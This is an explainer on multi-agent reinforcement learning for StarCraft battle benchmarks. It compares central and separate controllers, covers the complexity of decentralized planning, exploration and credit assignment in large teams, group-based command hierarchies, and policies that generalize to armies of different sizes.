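| One score per joint action | $10^{42}$ | none | exponential |
| Separate networks (MAPPO, IPPO) | 972 | none | linear, or flat if each unit has its own computer |
| In sequence, with attention (MAT) | 972 | 27 | roughly quadratic |
| In sequence, with a running summary (Sable, Mamba) | 972 | 27 | linear |

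The test with 1,024 agents used Neom, a task Mahjoub and colleagues built in which agents arrange themselves into a repeating pattern rather than fight. To fit the larger teams, they trained Sable on one time step at a time and processed the agents in chunks of 32, so its encoder could no longer share every agent's observation with every other agent. The version that saves the most memory therefore can't pool observations as fully as central control allows.

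These savings in computation probably matter little at StarCraft's usual scale. A controller that issues orders every 9 frames has more than a third of a second for each decision, and 729 comparisons are a small load. The savings matter more in training, which runs for millions of steps.

With separate policies, the total size of the team's observations also grows quadratically with the number of units if each unit's observation has a slot for every other unit, as in SMAC. When five Marines fight six, each Marine's observation has 10 slots, or 50 for the team. With 27 against 30, each has 56, or 1,512 for the team, and with 100 on each side the team's total would be 19,900. Daniel and colleagues and Mahjoub and colleagues both mention this growth as a reason why SMAX is hard to enlarge. A fixed-size observation, such as a list of the nearest ten units, would avoid it.

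### Why the smaller choice is the harder plan

Each separate policy chooses from 36 commands, while a naive central controller chooses from $10^{42}$ combinations of commands. In theory, however, the best set of separate policies is harder to find than the best central policy. Bernstein and colleagues study whether any policy earns at least a given total reward over a fixed number of steps. They assume that there are fewer steps than states and that the problem is given as complete tables of probabilities and rewards.

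| Model | Who decides, and from what | Difficulty over a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One controller, full state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One controller, partial view and memory | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more units, separate histories | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP | Three or more units whose views add up to the state | NEXP-complete |

A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tables. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory, but exact algorithms for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), which describe a controller with pooled views under fog of war, can take exponential time. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one may take far longer. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hardest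 problems in NEXP, because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ.

The proof for two agents shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start with the puzzle of filling a grid with tiles under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other, and turn it into a game. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if both agents have the same square and name different tiles.

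On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment takes only 40 steps to reveal the two squares, but the agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of all the grid's more than one million squares. A central controller that sees both squares has a far easier job because it only needs two tiles that fit each other, and it can use different ones in the next game.

This resolves the apparent paradox. An agent has few tiles to choose from, but the tile it names for one square has to fit whatever its partner might name for any square the partner might have. Likewise, a Marine that sees two enemies to its left has to act in a way that suits whatever the teammates it can't see may be seeing. A central controller can decide what to do in each situation separately.

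The two comparisons also measure different things. Planning for an MDP is easy relative to the size of its tables, but for 27 Marines the reward table has about $10^{42}$ entries for each state. Bernstein and colleagues hold the number of agents constant in their theorems, which show a jump in difficulty from one decision-maker to two (or three, when the agents' views together determine the state). The theorems therefore don't show how much harder it is to plan for 27 Marines than for five.

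With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always find the exact optimum for a Dec-POMDP or a POMDP, according to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). The paper's method gets within any chosen distance of the best value in finite time. SMAC battles have a time limit, so the results for a fixed number of steps are the relevant ones.

Problems with more structure can be much easier to solve. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that a Dec-MDP is merely NP-complete when no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. StarCraft units don't meet this condition, because a Marine that kills an enemy changes what its teammates see and whether they survive.

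A weaker kind of independence may better describe a large battle, where Marines on opposite flanks have little immediate effect on each other. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, consider agents in a network that interact only with their neighbours. Their method accounts for agents up to $\kappa$ links away, so the computation it needs depends on the size of the largest such neighbourhood instead of the whole network. The error shrinks in proportion to $\rho^{\kappa+1}$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, so if $\rho$ is ½, each further link halves it. The method is designed to find a policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one. In StarCraft, it would also have to handle neighbours that change as the units move.

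Worst-case results are weak evidence about any one benchmark, as Tessera and colleagues point out. The tiling game penalises every mismatch and doesn't let agents see what their partner is doing. A battle is more forgiving, because a badly aimed shot wastes a fraction of a second and teammates can often see the result. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write programs that won nearly every game in two of SMAC's hardest battles using local views, so near-perfect separate policies for those battles exist and are not especially hard to write.

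### Trying things together

Even when good policies exist, a larger team may take longer to find them. Foerster and colleagues tried splitting COMA's central critic into parts for individual agents that shared parameters, which could have helped it cope with larger teams. They found that the difficulty of exploring with several agents at once was the bottleneck, not the central critic, so they left the split critics for later work. They give no figures for this, and their largest team had five units, but the finding matters because it is natural to blame a central critic when a method fails to scale.

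When each unit explores independently, the team is unlikely to discover a tactic that needs several units to act together. In the SMAC experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues, each unit makes its own random choices, and the share of random commands falls from 100 percent to 5 percent over 50,000 steps. Suppose a new tactic requires five Marines to pick one particular command each, out of six legal ones, in the same step, and that none of them currently prefers it. With 5 percent random commands, the chance is $(0.05/6)^5$, or about 4 in 100 billion. When all commands are random, the chance is 1 in 7,776, but the rest of the battle is random too, so the team will probably lose anyway.

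Early SMAC results seem to fit this arithmetic only partly. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, QMIX won 49 percent of the battles of 27 Marines against 30, while IQL, VDN and COMA won none. They suggest that exploration was the bottleneck in many of the hardest battles. But the number of units is a poor guide to how well a method does. IQL won 99 percent of battles with 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side, where QMIX won 85 percent, yet IQL won none with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO later won at 27 against 30 with separate policies.

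### Finding one unit's share of the reward

Large teams also make it harder to tell which unit earned the reward. As a toy model, suppose each Marine's command randomly adds 1 to the team's reward or subtracts 1 from it, independently of the others. For any one Marine in a team of five, the other four add noise with a standard deviation of 2. In a team of 27, the other 26 add noise with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so a Marine would need about 6.5 times as many samples to measure its own effect equally well.

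If the Marines share one network, this penalty largely disappears, because 27 Marines produce 5.4 times as many examples per step as five. Sharing a network helps less when units have different roles.

COMA's counterfactual advantage removes the noise that teammates' actions add to each unit's learning signal, but only if its critic is accurate. With 27 Marines against 30, the critic's input includes the commands of 26 teammates. One-hot encoding these takes 936 numbers, because each Marine has 36 possible commands. Foerster and colleagues expected that larger teams would make central critics harder to train and exploration harder to coordinate.

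Neom is an extreme case because its reward depends on the average distance between the agents' pattern and the target pattern. With 1,024 agents, one agent's error counts for about a thousandth of that average. Independent PPO did well early in training and then got worse. Weak individual feedback is a plausible cause, but Mahjoub and colleagues also chose the settings on 16-agent tasks and didn't tune them for larger teams.

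Their SMAX results are mixed at more ordinary team sizes. The table gives the average return. The maximum is 2, half of which comes from winning.

| SMAX battle | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random armies, 5 units | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Random armies, 10 units | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Random armies, 20 units | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
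| 5 Marines v. 6 Marines | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| 10 Marines v. 11 Marines | 1.73 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| 27 Marines v. 30 Marines | 1.99 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.42 |

With random armies, every method got worse as the armies grew. Between 5 and 20 units, performance fell most for IPPO and QMIX and least for MAT and MAPPO. IPPO and MAPPO performed equally well with 5 units, so MAPPO's central critic seems to have helped more in the larger battles. But Sable fell from first place to third despite its central control.

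The trend reversed in the Marine battles, where four of the five methods did better with 27 Marines than with five, probably because the smaller team is outnumbered by a fifth and the larger one by only a ninth. IPPO beat MAPPO at every size in these battles. Results also vary between studies. Daniel and colleagues trained MAPPO for the same 20 million steps on the random battle with 20 units and got 1.53 instead of 1.29, a difference larger than most of the gaps between the top methods.

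### Commanding the army in groups

A team is more likely to discover a joint tactic if its units try actions together. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) used this idea to train one controller for 50 to 95 units, when most learning research on StarCraft battles used no more than 20 or 30.

At first the whole army is one group, and every unit receives the same command. Later the controller splits the army into two groups by position, and then splits each of those in two. Each unit has 17 possible commands: move or attack-move in one of eight directions, or stop. With 80 Marines there are about $10^{98}$ joint actions if each Marine chooses alone, but only 17 for one group, 289 for two and 83,521 for four. A random command sends a whole group in one direction for a step, so the army explores manoeuvres that 80 separate random choices would almost never produce.

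The controller carries what it learned with one group over to the smaller groups. Write $Q_\ell$ for the value of a group's command at level $\ell$, where the army has up to $2^\ell$ groups. The value for a smaller group starts from the value of the larger group it came from:

$$Q_{\ell+1}(s, a_g) = Q_\ell\big(s, \text{parent}(a_g)\big) + \Delta_\ell(s, a_g, g).$$

Here $a_g$ is the command for group $g$, $\text{parent}(a_g)$ is the same command given to the larger group, and $\Delta_\ell$ is a learned correction that starts close to zero. If the learned value of advancing is 5 for the single army, it starts at about 5 for each half, and training then adjusts it for situations where that half should do something different. The team's value is the average over its groups, so four groups need 68 scores. Battles fought with one group also train the levels with two and four, because two groups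 that receive the same command behave exactly like one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in five battles: 50 Hydralisks against 50, 80 Marines against 80, 80 Marines against 85, 60 Marines against 65, and 95 Zerglings against 50 Marines. Starting positions were random. The enemy stayed in place until a unit came within range, then fired at the closest target. The learners therefore had to find the enemy and attack a prepared defence, which put them at a disadvantage even when the numbers were equal.

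Across five training runs per battle, growing from one group to four consistently beat training with one or four groups from the start. The one-group controller learned quickly but levelled off, because units moving as a single block can't surround the enemy. The controller that began with four groups struggled to explore, especially when outnumbered. The full method learned to spread the army in a curved line around the enemy, so that more of its units could fire, and to have the groups arrive together. Without the inherited values, learning failed badly. Allowing up to eight groups made the final results slightly worse, possibly because groups became empty as units died.

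These are large battles, but the control is coarse. With 80 Marines in four groups, about 20 Marines receive the same order, and the game chooses their targets during an attack-move. The controller therefore can't assign seven shots to one enemy or pull back a single wounded Marine. The results show that grouping solves much of the exploration problem for positioning, but not whether a learner could control 80 individual units.

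Later work on SMAC-style battles has mostly used smaller armies. The largest teams that Daniel and colleagues and Mahjoub and colleagues trained in their tests were the 27 Marines and the random armies of 20 units. Daniel and colleagues suspect that current benchmarks have too few agents to show the benefit of larger, more expressive networks, and they list the lack of tasks with very many agents as a limitation of their study.

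### Armies that change size

A policy trained for 27 Marines against 30 usually can't be used for 28 against 31, because the slots SMAC provides for units are fixed, with none for a 31st enemy. A transformer such as MAT can process a list of any length, but if each entry is an observation with a slot for every unit, the entries get longer as the army grows. Pooling the units' observations doesn't solve this.

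Central and separate controllers can handle more units in the same way. The network can summarise any number of units in a fixed set of numbers, and either score each enemy with the same function or leave out the choice of enemy. The greedy MDP's controller scored each enemy.

Shao and colleagues took the second route with separate policies that share one network. Each unit divides its surroundings into eight sectors. For each sector, it records the sum and the maximum of how close its teammates are, the same for enemies, and the distance to obstacles. With its own hit points and weapon cooldown, that makes 42 numbers. Adding the 42 from the previous step and the unit's last command gives 93 inputs, however many units are in the battle. The unit then chooses to move in one of eight directions or attack the weakest enemy in range.

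To prepare for the battle of 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings, the Marines trained in stages, fighting 10 against 12, then 15 against 20, then 20 against 25. The final policy won 92 percent of the 20-against-30 battles. A hand-written rule that always attacked the weakest enemy in range won none. The learned policy chose targets the same way, so its advantage over that rule came from movement. A simpler rule, to attack the closest enemy, won 87 percent.

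Shao and colleagues ran the same policy, without further training, with 40 Marines against 60 Zerglings, and it won 80.5 percent of battles. Doubling the number of units roughly doubles the sums each Marine receives, which may make them larger than any the network saw in training, while the maximums stay in the same range. Shao and colleagues report no result for a hand-written rule at this size, so the 12-point drop could also be because the larger battle is harder.
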